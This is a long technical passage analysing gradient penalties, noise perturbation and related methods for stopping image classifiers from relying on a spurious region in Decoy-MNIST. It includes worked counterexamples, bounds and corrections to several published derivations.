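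The conclusion about smoothness still holds in an exactly solvable case with two training inputs, (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. Either feature predicts the label perfectly, and both have the same fixed length scale θ. The features disagree at (1, −1), where a model that used only the core feature would predict 1 and one that used only the spurious feature would predict −1.

| Length scale θ | Prediction at (1, −1), labels only | Prediction at (1, −1), labels and zero slopes |
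|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.98 |

The functions with short and long length scales are both exactly flat along x<sub>2</sub> at the training inputs. With short length scales, the zero slopes have almost no effect two units away, and the prediction falls back towards 0. With long length scales, the zero slopes almost remove the dependence on the spurious feature.

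Heo and colleagues also trained a small neural network on two-dimensional points, with the vertical coordinate as the spurious feature. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical beside each training point but curved in between, so the vertical coordinate could still change the prediction. A weight decay of 1 made the whole boundary nearly vertical. Training on interval bounds gave nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay. The earlier version of the paper gives the weaker weight decay as 0.0001 instead of zero, which is about what Ross and colleagues used.

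The picture shows one small dataset whose scale favours the effect. The vertical axis runs from about −20 to 20 and the horizontal axis from about −3 to 4. If two training points were 5 units apart vertically, a logit could change by 5 between them with a curvature of only 0.8.

### What covering the region guarantees

Theorem 2 is the matching result for perturbation. Heo and colleagues call an input *covered* if the trained model's loss there is below a small threshold. They define C as the largest distance, along the spurious feature, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. The theorem is

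$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest change in x<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> the largest output. One can make the right-hand side small by reducing C, without making α/β small.

This proof also has a faulty step. To bound the slope of f, Heo and colleagues factor the largest distance out of a sum whose terms can have opposite signs, but terms that cancel in the output need not cancel in the slope. If two training inputs differ only in x<sub>2</sub>, at −1 and 1, with labels −1 and 1 and a length scale of 10, the slope halfway between them is about 1, but their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.01.

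A simpler version is correct, and it applies to any model with a limited slope. Suppose that the slope along the region is never steeper than L, and that for every image each possible region value is within C of one where the output is within τ of its target. Then for any two region values s and s′,

$$|f(c,s)-f(c,s')|\;\le\;2\,(LC+\tau)$$

If training covers every value that the region can take, C is zero and the steepness L no longer matters. The model can then use the strokes as flexibly as we like. The gradient penalty has no comparable guarantee, because the term Mh²/4 remains even when the penalty is zero.

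A small C is hard to achieve. For a 7, a worst-case search that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 covers shades from about 0.21 to 0.41, which leaves a white patch 0.59 outside that range. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a network, trained against worst-case perturbations, whose gradients were nearly zero all around the training data but changed direction just off it. So perturbing within a small limit can also produce a model that is flat only near its data. Large regions are also hard to cover. Ten uniform shades cover the original patch adequately if test patches are always uniform, but 16 pixels that vary independently in ten steps have 10<sup>16</sup> combinations.

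### Why trained networks often avoid the staircase

The counterexamples prove that functions with zero penalty can depend on the region, but not that training finds such functions. On the original Decoy-MNIST it apparently doesn't, even though that is the dataset for which a staircase is easiest to write down. With the penalty on the patch, Ross and colleagues' network recovered the accuracy it had on ordinary MNIST, despite its light weight decay. Heo and colleagues likewise report that all the methods did equally well on the original dataset, which is why they built a harder one.

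In another experiment, Ross and colleagues made 5-by-5 colour images in which two rules each predicted the class perfectly. One rule was whether the four corners matched, and the other was whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. An ordinary network consistently learned the corner rule. Penalizing the corner gradients on about 5% of the training images made it switch to the other rule, and 50 images (0.2%) were enough when every training batch included some of them. The network changed its rule for the whole dataset, even though a flexible function could have been flat at those 50 images and used the corners everywhere else. At intermediate settings, it learned a mixture of both rules.

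*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) tests for a similar failure in networks trained with a penalty on the gradient of the whole image. If these networks had only hidden their gradients, attacks that follow the gradient would fail, but other small changes would still fool them. Finlay reports that this didn't happen, and that the penalty was competitive with training on worst-case perturbations. This is evidence against staircases with very narrow steps, but adversarial attacks usually make small changes, so it is little evidence about how a model responds when a dark patch turns white.

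Weight decay is part of the explanation. Consider a network with one layer of smooth hidden units φ:

$$f(s)=\sum_j b_j\,\varphi(w_js+a_j),\qquad f''(s)=\sum_j b_jw_j^2\,\varphi''(w_js+a_j)$$

The slope contains products b<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub>, and the curvature contains b<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub>². Halving all these weights therefore cuts the steepest possible slope to a quarter and the greatest possible curvature to an eighth. A staircase needs far more curvature than a gentle dependence on the strokes, so weight decay discourages the staircase first. (ReLU networks bend only at kinks, but Heo and colleagues derive a similar dependence on weight size for them.) Gradient descent also tends to find simple functions before complicated ones, and ten separate steps are more complicated than a ramp.

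That tendency doesn't reliably help the penalty, however. Networks learn shortcuts partly because the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule. With Heo and colleagues' half-image decoys, models trained with the penalty alone still depended a good deal on the decoy. A preference for simplicity rules out the staircase only if reading the strokes is simpler than using the region in some locally flat way, which may not be true when the region is large and the cue is obvious.

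Smoothing also limits the core features, because weight decay applies to the strokes as well as the patch. Halving the weights, as above, also reduces the slope available for the core features to a quarter. If the curvature is at most 100 in every direction, the input must move at least 0.32 from a logit's peak for the logit to fall by 5. This may be harmless for digits whose strokes differ in many pixels, but not for a diagnosis that depends on a faint texture. Heo and colleagues note that a Gaussian process could have a long length scale for the spurious feature alone, whereas for deep networks one can usually impose only overall smoothness. They tried weight decays from 0.0001 to 10 for the penalty. On their digit dataset, they could choose among these by validation accuracy because the validation images had mismatched decoys.

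Perturbation avoids this drawback but requires choosing what to put in the region. Ross and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer the penalty, because random shades are an obvious choice for a grey patch but other kinds of data need their own perturbations. They also pointed out that human masks can be imprecise. If a mask covers part of a stroke by mistake, replacement deletes that part from the altered image, while the penalty leaves it visible and only discourages the model from using it.

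## The case for penalizing gradients throughout the region, not only at the data

A smooth staircase has zero slope at every training shade but is steep in between. One could therefore keep the gradient penalty and measure the gradient in more places. Ghitu and colleagues do this with R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), which penalizes the largest region gradient within a set distance of each training image. Other methods penalize some average of the gradients.

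### Limiting the slope everywhere

Let ξ be a change to the region's pixels and ‖ξ‖ its Euclidean length. Suppose that the region gradient is no longer than δ at every image that differs from x only in the region and lies within a distance R of x. On the straight line from x to x + ξ, the output changes by at most δ per unit of distance, so by the mean value theorem

$$|f(x+\xi)-f(x)|\;\le\;\delta\,\|\xi\|\qquad\text{whenever }\|\xi\|\le R$$

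The bound for a model that is flat only at the training shades had an extra term, Mh²/4, for the curvature between them. Limiting the slope throughout the region removes that term, so the bound holds however much the model curves within that limit. For example, turning the patch of a 7 into the patch of a 3 changes 16 pixels by about 0.39 each, a distance of about 1.6. If the slope limit δ is 0.1, no logit can change by more than 0.16.

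Larger regions need a smaller δ because changing every pixel from black to white moves the input a distance of 4 for the 16-pixel patch but about 20 for a region of 392 pixels. The bound also doesn't cover patches farther than R from the training patch.

### The average version

The largest slope is hard to compute, and it may occur only at some odd image that nobody will ever meet. The *Gaussian Poincaré inequality* uses an average instead:

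$$\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon\big[f(x+m\odot\epsilon)\big]\;\le\;\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

The left side is the variance of the output under additive region noise, and the right side is a gradient penalty of strength σ², averaged over the noisy images instead of measured at the original. When σ is small, both sides are close to σ²‖g‖², as the small-noise link suggests, but the inequality holds for every σ.

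To see why, take a single pixel and write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree, all uncorrelated with one another under Gaussian noise. If the polynomial of degree k contributes a<sub>k</sub>² to the output's variance, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f]=\sum_{k\ge1}a_k^2,\qquad \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f')^2\big]=\sum_{k\ge1}k\,a_k^2$$

The gradient side multiplies each degree-k contribution by k, so the two sides are equal for a straight line, differ by a factor of two for a pure quadratic, and can differ greatly for a function that oscillates quickly.

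Engineers use inequalities of this kind to find out which inputs of a slow simulation matter. The usual measure is the *total Sobol index*. If s is the input of interest, c stands for all the others, s′ is an independent fresh draw of s and D is the output's total variance, the index is

$$S^{\text{tot}}=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(c,s)-f(c,s'))^2\big]}{D}$$

The numerator is half the mean squared change in the output when one redraws s and leaves everything else alone, which is exactly what region replacement does to a patch. The cheaper *derivative-based sensitivity measure* is the mean squared slope, ν = 𝔼[(∂f/∂s)²]. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that

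$$S^{\text{tot}}\le\frac{\nu}{\pi^2D}\ \ (s\text{ uniform on }[0,1]),\qquad S^{\text{tot}}\le\frac{\sigma^2\nu}{D}\ \ (s\text{ normal with variance }\sigma^2)$$

and that neither constant can be improved. For a patch of uniform shade, the first bound suits replacement with a random shade and the second suits noise shared by the whole patch. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, work out the constants for other distributions. They suggest dismissing an input as unimportant if its upper bound is below, say, 5%.

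Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, report that derivative measures generally take much less computing time than Sobol indices. This advantage doesn't carry over from simulations to networks, because two forward passes give one sample of the output change, while a gradient also needs a backward pass. The theory also assumes that s is independent of c. In Decoy-MNIST the digit determines the shade, so one has to redraw the patches before measuring anything. Penalizing gradients throughout the region therefore requires choosing what to put there, which Ross and colleagues wanted to avoid. The altered images don't need labels, though, since the penalty involves only the gradient.

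### Jumps and gaps

The Poincaré inequality requires that a function can be recovered by integrating its slope. A step from 0 to 1 fails this requirement. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the mean squared slope is zero although the output varies. The same is true of the staircase that rounds to the nearest digit, so no gradient penalty can detect its variation, however many points one measures. Continuous functions can fail the requirement too. Roustant and colleagues give the example of the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere.

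The logits of a ReLU network satisfy the requirement because they are continuous and the kinks between their linear pieces take up no distance. Such a network can approximate a jump only with a steep ramp, which has a large mean squared slope.

Sampling gradients at noisy copies of an image can miss a steep, narrow ramp. Suppose that the noise has σ = 0.1 and that a logit rises from 0 to 1 along a ramp 0.001 wide, centred 0.1 away from the training shade. The output's variance is 0.13 and the Poincaré bound is 24, so the inequality holds easily. But with ten noisy copies, there is a 98% chance that none lands on the ramp and the measured penalty is zero. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the same ten copies lands beyond the ramp, where the output is different. Comparing outputs is therefore a much more reliable way to find a hidden step than sampling gradients. Over many training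 steps, some copies will land on the ramp, but the measured penalty will be zero on most steps and enormous on a few.

The distribution of region values must also have no gaps. Roustant and colleagues point out that the inequality fails for a variable that is uniform on the union of (0, 1) and (2, 3), because a smooth function can be 0 on the first interval, 1 on the second, and rise only between them. The ten shades of Decoy-MNIST are an extreme case. If we replaced each patch with one of the ten shades at random and penalized the gradient there, the smooth staircase would still have a penalty of zero, even though the ordinary loss on those images would be very high. The gradient penalty therefore also has to cover shades that never occur in the data.

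### Steep but harmless

A small mean squared gradient guarantees a small output variance, but a small variance doesn't guarantee a small gradient. Consider the ripple

$$f(r)=0.01\,\sin(r/0.001)$$

where r is the change in one region pixel. This output never moves more than 0.01 from its middle value, and its variance under noise is about 0.00005. Its slope, however, swings between −10 and 10, so its mean squared gradient is about 50. At σ = 0.1 the Poincaré bound is 0.5, ten thousand times the true variance. A straight line with a slope of 7.07 has the same mean squared gradient, and its output has a standard deviation of 0.71. The penalty treats the ripple and the line alike, though only the line would affect many predictions.

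Sobol’ and Kucherenko give a milder example with four inputs, each uniform on [0, 1]:

$$f=\sum_{i=1}^4\big(x_i-\tfrac12\big)+50\,\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big)^5$$

Inputs 1 and 2 have the same total Sobol index, 0.289. But the mean squared slope is 1.22 for input 1 and 3.26 for input 2, more than for the other three inputs combined. The paper concludes that derivatives are good for finding unimportant inputs but can rank the important ones wrongly.

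A frequency analysis by Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, helps to explain this. They study maps that show which pixels a trained network relies on, but the mathematics applies equally to penalties. They break the output into waves along each pixel's value (not across the picture). Taking the gradient multiplies a wave of angular frequency k by k, which exaggerates fast ripples. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise multiplies the wave by e<sup>−k²σ²/2</sup>, which suppresses them. The combined factor is

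$$k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

and it peaks at k = 1/σ. An averaged gradient therefore mostly measures waves of about that frequency, and changing σ can change which pixels seem important.

Mehrpanah and colleagues give a similar but incorrect formula for the average of the *squared* gradient, in which noise also suppresses fast waves. Their derivation squares the smoothed gradient instead of smoothing the squared gradient. For the ripple at σ = 0.1, their formula gives practically zero, but the true average stays near 50 because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel.

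The order of averaging and squaring matters for training too. *SmoothGrad* is an explanation method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and one can penalize the square of that average. For Gaussian region noise, the two ways of averaging give a lower and an upper bound on the output's variance (with ∇f here meaning the region gradient):

$$\sigma^2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla f\big\|^2\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}[f]\;\le\;\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f\big\|^2$$

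The lower bound is the degree-one term of the Hermite sum. The table compares them for four functions of r at σ = 0.1. The second row shows the model from the previous section whose score for the right answer falls whenever the patch and the strokes disagree.

| Function | σ² × squared slope at the data | σ² × squared mean slope | Output variance | σ² × mean squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 7.07r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
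| Hump, −31r² | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Ripple, 0.01 sin(r/0.001) | 1 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Steep ramp, 0.1 from the data | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 24 |

A SmoothGrad penalty correctly ignores the ripple, but it also ignores the hump at any σ, because the upward slopes on one side cancel the downward slopes on the other. Ghitu and colleagues tried a SmoothGrad penalty, which they called Smooth-R3, and on Decoy-MNIST its worst-group accuracy was no better than the ordinary penalty's. Humps would explain this result, though Ghitu and colleagues didn't test for them.

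### R4

R4 uses the largest gradient instead of an average, so nothing can cancel. Its loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<R}\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|$$

As with worst-case perturbation, the exact maximum is out of reach, and Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways.

Rand-R4 draws k random changes to the region, computes the gradient after each, and keeps the largest. This takes k forward and backward passes per image. Adv-R4 searches for the change that gives the largest gradient with k steps of projected gradient descent, which takes about twice as much computation. Both can miss the true maximum and so underestimate it.

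Cert-R4 can only overestimate the largest gradient in the region. It extends interval bound propagation to the backward pass. For example, a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative gets a slope anywhere from 0 to 1. This gives a range for each entry of the gradient that is certain to contain the true value. Evaluating the bound takes only about two forward and backward passes, but training also has to differentiate it with respect to the weights. The ranges widen with every layer, and Ghitu and colleagues didn't apply Cert-R4 to their two largest networks, ResNet-18 and BERT.

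Adding noise to words makes no sense, so for text the sampled and adversarial versions replace the known misleading words with others from a list and measure the gradient with respect to each word's embedding.

The theory behind R4 contains a mistake that turns out not to matter for its main guarantee. Ghitu and colleagues want to show that if the region gradient is at most δ throughout the ball, the output can change by at most

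$$\delta R\left(1+\tfrac12R\right)$$

They use a second-order Taylor expansion and wrongly claim that a bound on the gradient "trivially" bounds the Hessian as well. The ripple's slope never exceeds 10, yet its second derivative reaches 10,000, and making the ripple ten times narrower and ten times lower would leave the slope limit the same but raise the curvature to 100,000. A limit on the curvature, however, does restrict how far the gradient can change. The published version still contains the false claim. Their bound is nevertheless true, because the mean value theorem gives the bound δR directly, without the Hessian, and δR is smaller than their bound.

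The mistake does undermine their argument that R4 is better in principle than worst-case perturbation. They say that the method of Heo and colleagues neglects the higher-order term ½δR², but that method limits changes in the output over the whole ball, which already includes the effects of slope, curvature and everything else.

Their second argument, that output perturbation gets worse as the region grows, relies on a loose bound. For a linear model with k region pixels, they bound the length of the region's weight vector by √k·τ/R when Heo and colleagues' method limits the output change within the ball to τ, and by τ for R4. But the worst change of length R points along the weights and changes the output by exactly R times their length, so the weights have length at most τ/R, without the √k. The two bounds also aren't comparable, because τ limits the gradient in the R4 bound and the output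 change in the other. In a linear model, limiting the worst output change is equivalent to limiting the gradient.

The image versions of all three algorithms, as described, also don't match the loss. The loss penalizes the *size* of the region gradient, but they compute how much the gradient *changes* between x and the altered image. If a logit rises linearly with the patch's brightness, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the change is zero however steep the slope. One needs both quantities. If the region gradient is at most G at the training image and changes by at most Δ within the ball, it is at most G + Δ throughout, and the mean value bound applies with δ = G + Δ. Ghitu and colleagues say they aim to reduce both, and their adversarial version for text searches for the largest gradient, as the loss requires. Their image models depended less on the patch than models with the ordinary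 penalty did, so the code may well penalize the size too.

### Adding up gradients along a path

*Integrated gradients* is an explanation method that follows the straight line from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x and adds up the slopes on the way. The score of pixel i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If x′ is the same image with a different patch, only the patch's pixels have non-zero scores, and their sum is the change in output from replacing the patch. Penalizing the square of that sum is in effect a perturbation method, and one could compute the penalty from two forward passes without any gradients.

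The usual baseline is an uninformative input such as a blank image. With that baseline, the digit's strokes fade along with the patch, so the patch's score no longer measures the effect of changing the patch alone. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) trains a text classifier so that such scores match targets a person has set for chosen words. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes using a previously trained model's scores as the targets instead, and warns that they carry over that model's biases. On Decoy-MNIST, such targets would train the second model to keep using the patch.

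The main obstacle is the amount of computation. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that integrated gradients typically need 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, and cites a report of training that took up to 30 times longer. It proposes *expected gradients*, which draw the baseline at random from the training set and measure the slope at a random point on the path from that baseline to the image. A few draws per training step are enough because the errors average out over training.

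If the baselines differed from the image only in the patch's shade, this would also catch the hump. Each slope is multiplied by x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>, which changes sign along with the slope, so the two sides of the hump no longer cancel. For a straight line, the products do cancel if the patch has the average shade, but not if it is lighter or darker.

Even expected gradients can be slow to compute. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured 1.12 seconds per training step for a ResNet-50 with 32 baselines, against 0.0086 seconds for its own method, which also used less than a third of the memory. The faster method relies on networks without bias terms (the constants added at each layer). In a ReLU network without these terms, doubling an image's brightness doubles every logit, so the gradient is constant along the path from a black image to the actual one.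 Each pixel's integrated gradient is then its value times the ordinary gradient at the image. For a known spurious region, this shortcut defeats the purpose of penalizing gradients throughout the region, because the penalty again depends only on the gradient at the training image.

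## How large the perturbation is compared with the curvature

The approximation that links additive noise to the gradient penalty leaves out terms of order σ⁴. These terms matter more when the noise changes the region's values by a large amount relative to the distance over which the output curves.

Take an output that depends only on r, the change in the patch's shade from its training value:

$$f(r)=\cos(r/\ell)$$

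Here ℓ is a length, not the loss. The output falls from 1 at r = 0 to −1 at a distance of about 3.1ℓ, so it curves more sharply when ℓ is smaller. The slope at r = 0 is zero, so the gradient penalty is also zero for any ℓ and λ.

Now add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to r. The average output is e<sup>−σ²/2ℓ²</sup>, and the average squared output is ½(1 + e<sup>−2σ²/ℓ²</sup>). Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives

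$$\mathrm{Var}[f]=\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-\sigma^2/\ell^2}\right)^2$$

The variance depends only on the ratio σ/ℓ. It is about 0.00005 when the ratio is 0.1, 0.20 when the ratio is 1, and 0.50 when the ratio is 3. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the variance by about 4,000, whereas it would multiply the variance of a linear output by 100.

### The terms of order σ⁴

To get these terms for any smooth output, we have to expand it as far as the third derivatives. With g for the region gradient and H for the region's part of the Hessian, as before, the variance is

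$$\mathrm{Var}[f]=\sigma^2\|g\|^2+\sigma^4\Big(\tfrac12\|H\|_F^2+g^\top\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\Big)+O(\sigma^6)$$

Here ‖H‖<sub>F</sub>² is the sum of the squares of the entries of H. For a single pixel, the term containing it comes from ½f″ε² in the Taylor expansion, which has variance ½σ⁴f″² because ε² has variance 2σ⁴. The last term comes from the correlation between the linear and cubic parts of the expansion. It can be negative, and it is zero when the gradient is zero.

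At the top of the cosine, f″ = −1/ℓ², so the formula gives ½(σ/ℓ)⁴. When σ/ℓ = 0.1, this is 0.00005, within about 1% of the exact variance. The table also includes results for a training shade at the cosine's steepest point. The gradient penalty has strength σ² throughout.

| σ/ℓ | Peak: gradient penalty | Peak: σ⁴ term | Peak: actual variance | Steepest point: gradient penalty | Steepest point: actual variance |
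|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0037 | 0.09 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the noise covers so many bends that the starting point no longer affects the variance, but the gradient penalty is still 0 at one point and 9 at the other. The σ⁴ term doesn't help, because it overestimates the variance by a factor of 81.

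Noise also shifts the average output, by about ½σ² tr H. A loss that compares noisy outputs with the clean one includes this shift:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+m\odot\epsilon)-f(x))^2\big]=\sigma^2\|g\|^2+\sigma^4\Big(\tfrac12\|H\|_F^2+\tfrac14(\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2+g^\top\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\Big)+O(\sigma^6)$$

For one pixel with no slope, this comes to ¾σ⁴f″². In large regions, the shift can matter much more than the variance. If 392 pixels have the same curvature and don't interact, the tr H term is 196 times the ‖H‖<sub>F</sub>² term.

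Rifai and colleagues also derived a squared-Hessian term for noisy training, but with a coefficient of ¼. They took the average fourth power of the noise to be σ⁴, whereas for Gaussian noise it is 3σ⁴. For the cosine at σ/ℓ = 0.1, the actual mean squared change is 0.000074. A coefficient of ¼ gives 0.000025, and a coefficient of ¾ gives 0.000075.

To control curvature around the training points more directly, they proposed measuring the gradient penalty at noisy inputs:

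$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\epsilon)\|^2=\lambda\|g\|^2+\lambda\sigma^2\Big(\|H\|_F^2+g^\top\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\Big)+O(\lambda\sigma^4)$$

The printed coefficient of the squared Hessian is 2λσ², but it should be λσ². With ordinary noise, σ alone determines the weight on curvature. Here, raising λ also increases that weight, without making the noise any larger.

### Two distances to compare with σ

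The cosine's ℓ tells us whether a few terms of the expansion are enough. It doesn't tell us whether the gradient term is the largest of them. Leaving aside the correlation term, the curvature part of the variance is small compared with the gradient part only if

$$\sigma\ll\frac{\|g\|}{\|H\|_F}$$

The right-hand side is roughly the distance over which the slope changes by its own size. For the cosine, it equals ℓ halfway (in phase) between the peak and the steepest point, but shrinks to zero at the peak. So at some points the gradient term is not the main one however small the noise is, though with very small noise the variance missed by the gradient term is also very small. Training with a gradient penalty moves the model towards such points, because it shrinks ‖g‖ but does not directly penalize ‖H‖<sub>F</sub>.

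The size of the perturbation also depends on how correlated the noise is across pixels. Suppose a logit depends on the average shade of a Decoy-MNIST patch, with a peak at the shade for a 7 and a trough at the shade for a 3. The two shades are 0.39 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so ℓ is about 0.125. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 on each of the 16 pixels moves the average shade by about 0.025, so the ratio to ℓ is 0.2 and the variance is 0.0008. If all the pixels share one noise value with σ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.8 and the variance is 0.11.

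Replacing the patch with one of the ten training shades at random moves the average shade by 0.37 (root mean square), a ratio of about 3. The variance is then 0.445, almost 600 times the variance from the independent noise. The gradient penalty and the effect of the independent noise on this logit are both close to zero, so the penalty is a good guide to that effect, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect of replacement is.

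### Noise as heat flow

Averaging a function over Gaussian noise has the same effect as letting heat spread. If the function gives the initial temperature at each point, its average under noise of variance s is the temperature after a time proportional to s. Grandvalet and colleagues used this connection to work out when Taylor expansions of the noisy loss are reliable.

Write 𝓛(x) for the loss at an image with its label fixed, and Δ for the sum of the second derivatives with respect to the region's pixels. The heat equation then gives an exact formula for the noisy loss:

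$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal L(x+m\odot\epsilon)=\mathcal L(x)+\tfrac12\int_0^{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}\,\Delta\mathcal L\big(x+\sqrt{s}\,m\odot z\big)\,ds$$

where z is standard Gaussian noise. The second-order expansion replaces everything inside the integral with its value at the training image. That works if Δ𝓛 stays nearly the same as far out as the noise reaches. This is why the expansion's accuracy depends on the network's global smoothness. Assuming such smoothness, Grandvalet and colleagues also bound how often a random draw gives a loss far from the average, and they suggest that combining noise with a smoothness penalty could be worthwhile.

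*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) has a related theorem about a network's internal representation. If the first derivatives can't change faster than a fixed rate β, the mean squared change under zero-mean noise equals the gradient term plus an error of order σ³, or σ⁴ for suitably symmetric noise. This is again a condition on global smoothness, because β has to hold everywhere. For the cosine, β = 1/ℓ², and the same reasoning bounds the mean squared change at the peak by ¾(σ/ℓ)⁴ for any amount of noise. The bound is almost exact when σ/ℓ is 0.1. When σ/ℓ is 1, the bound is 0.75, about twice the true value, and when σ/ℓ is 3, it is too loose to be useful.

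One might hope to handle larger noise by adding more terms. The full series for the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}f(x+m\odot\epsilon)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\sigma^{2k}}{2^k\,k!}\,\Delta^kf(x)$$

*Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) states this series for functions that stay below M exp(a‖x‖²), when σ² < 1/(2a). For the cosine, the series converges at any noise level. But when σ/ℓ = 3, individual terms reach 17 before they shrink, and they nearly cancel, leaving a total of 0.011.

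Limited growth isn't enough by itself to make the series converge. The function 1/(1 + r²) is smooth and never exceeds 1, but at r = 0 its series is

$$1-\sigma^2+3\sigma^4-15\sigma^6+105\sigma^8-\ldots$$

and the terms eventually grow for every σ above zero. At σ = 0.5, stopping after the σ², σ⁴ and σ⁶ terms gives 0.75, 0.94 and 0.70, while the true average is 0.84. Penalizing more derivatives at the training image is therefore not a general way to reproduce the effect of large noise.

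A chain of small penalties can do better. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020) divides the heat flow into n steps. At each step, a new model learns to match the previous one, with a small gradient penalty:

$$f_{k+1}=\arg\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[(f(x)-f_k(x))^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\Big]$$

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along the whole cosine and σ/ℓ = 3. Averaging the cosine over noise reduces its amplitude from 1 to 0.011. One large penalty step reduces it to 0.18, ten smaller steps to 0.024, and a hundred to 0.012. The penalty results depend on having inputs all along the curve. If every training input is at a peak, where the gradient is zero, the cosine incurs no penalty and the steps leave it unchanged.

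### When the model misses its targets

Bishop dropped the curvature term, σ²ρ tr H, because the average residual ρ is close to zero at the optimum. But residuals can be large early in training, or on a mislabeled image that the model doesn't fit.

Suppose that the cosine's target at the training shade is 0.8. The output there is 1, so the residual is 0.2 and the clean loss is 0.04. The second-order formula for the noisy loss is

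$$0.04-0.2\,(\sigma/\ell)^2$$

As in the earlier example with f(s) = s², noise lowers the loss by moving the output towards its target, and the effect is larger when the output curves more sharply. Rifai and colleagues warned that if a model's predictions are too high or too low on average, noise may lead training to very large curvature and a poor solution.

The formula goes below zero once σ/ℓ passes 0.45, which is impossible for an average of squares. The exact noisy loss falls to a minimum of 0.026 at σ/ℓ = 0.39 and then rises, reaching 0.24 at σ/ℓ = 1. So for a given σ, a cosine with ℓ of about 2.6σ has a lower noisy loss than an output that stays at 1 whatever the shade, which means training with noise favors some dependence on the patch. A model that could lower its whole output to 0.8 would have an even lower loss, so this only matters when something else prevents a good fit.

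Cross-entropy has a similar term. For two classes, let p be the probability of the correct class and z its logit minus the other class's logit. Noise then adds

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2(1-p)\Big(p\,\|m\odot\nabla z\|^2-\mathrm{tr}\,H_z\Big)+\ldots$$

to the loss, where H<sub>z</sub> is the region's Hessian for z. The curvature term does shrink as p approaches 1, which is why Ballyk and colleagues expect the approximation to improve during training. But the factor 1 − p multiplies the gradient term too, so the curvature term doesn't become any smaller *relative to* the penalty. Dropping it requires their other condition, that the model is locally linear along the noise.

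Small noise can therefore sometimes penalize a peak where the gradient penalty is zero. If z has a cosine peak at the training shade, with p = 0.9 and σ/ℓ = 0.1, the noise adds about 0.0005 to the loss, while the gradient penalty adds nothing. If z has a trough there instead, the noise lowers the loss by about the same amount.

### How large the remainder is in real networks

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, measured how much of the effect of noise comes from first derivatives. They added Gaussian noise of equal variance to the input and every hidden layer. They calculated the first-derivative term from the network's slopes, then subtracted it from the actual average increase in loss over 1,000 noise draws. The remainder includes the residual-weighted curvature and all higher-order terms.

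They used networks with six layers of 256 units and tried noise variances of 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4 on a set of small photographs and a set of house prices, with 250 random initializations. The first-derivative term was larger than the remainder in every case, and in ten networks it stayed larger for the first 100 training steps. In another experiment, with a variance of 0.1, networks trained with the first-derivative term instead of noise had similar test losses to networks trained with noise.

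These results show that first derivatives can account for most of the effect even when the noise isn't small, but the results apply less to a spurious region than they might seem to. A remainder can be smaller than the first-derivative term and still be nearly as large. Wide networks also behave almost linearly at the start of training, as Camuto and colleagues point out, so a first-derivative approximation should work best then. Noise in the last hidden layer reaches the output through a linear map, so under squared loss it leaves no remainder. Finally, nobody had trained these networks to have small gradients. Where a penalty has brought the region gradient close to zero, as at the cosine's peak, the remainder can be nearly the whole effect.

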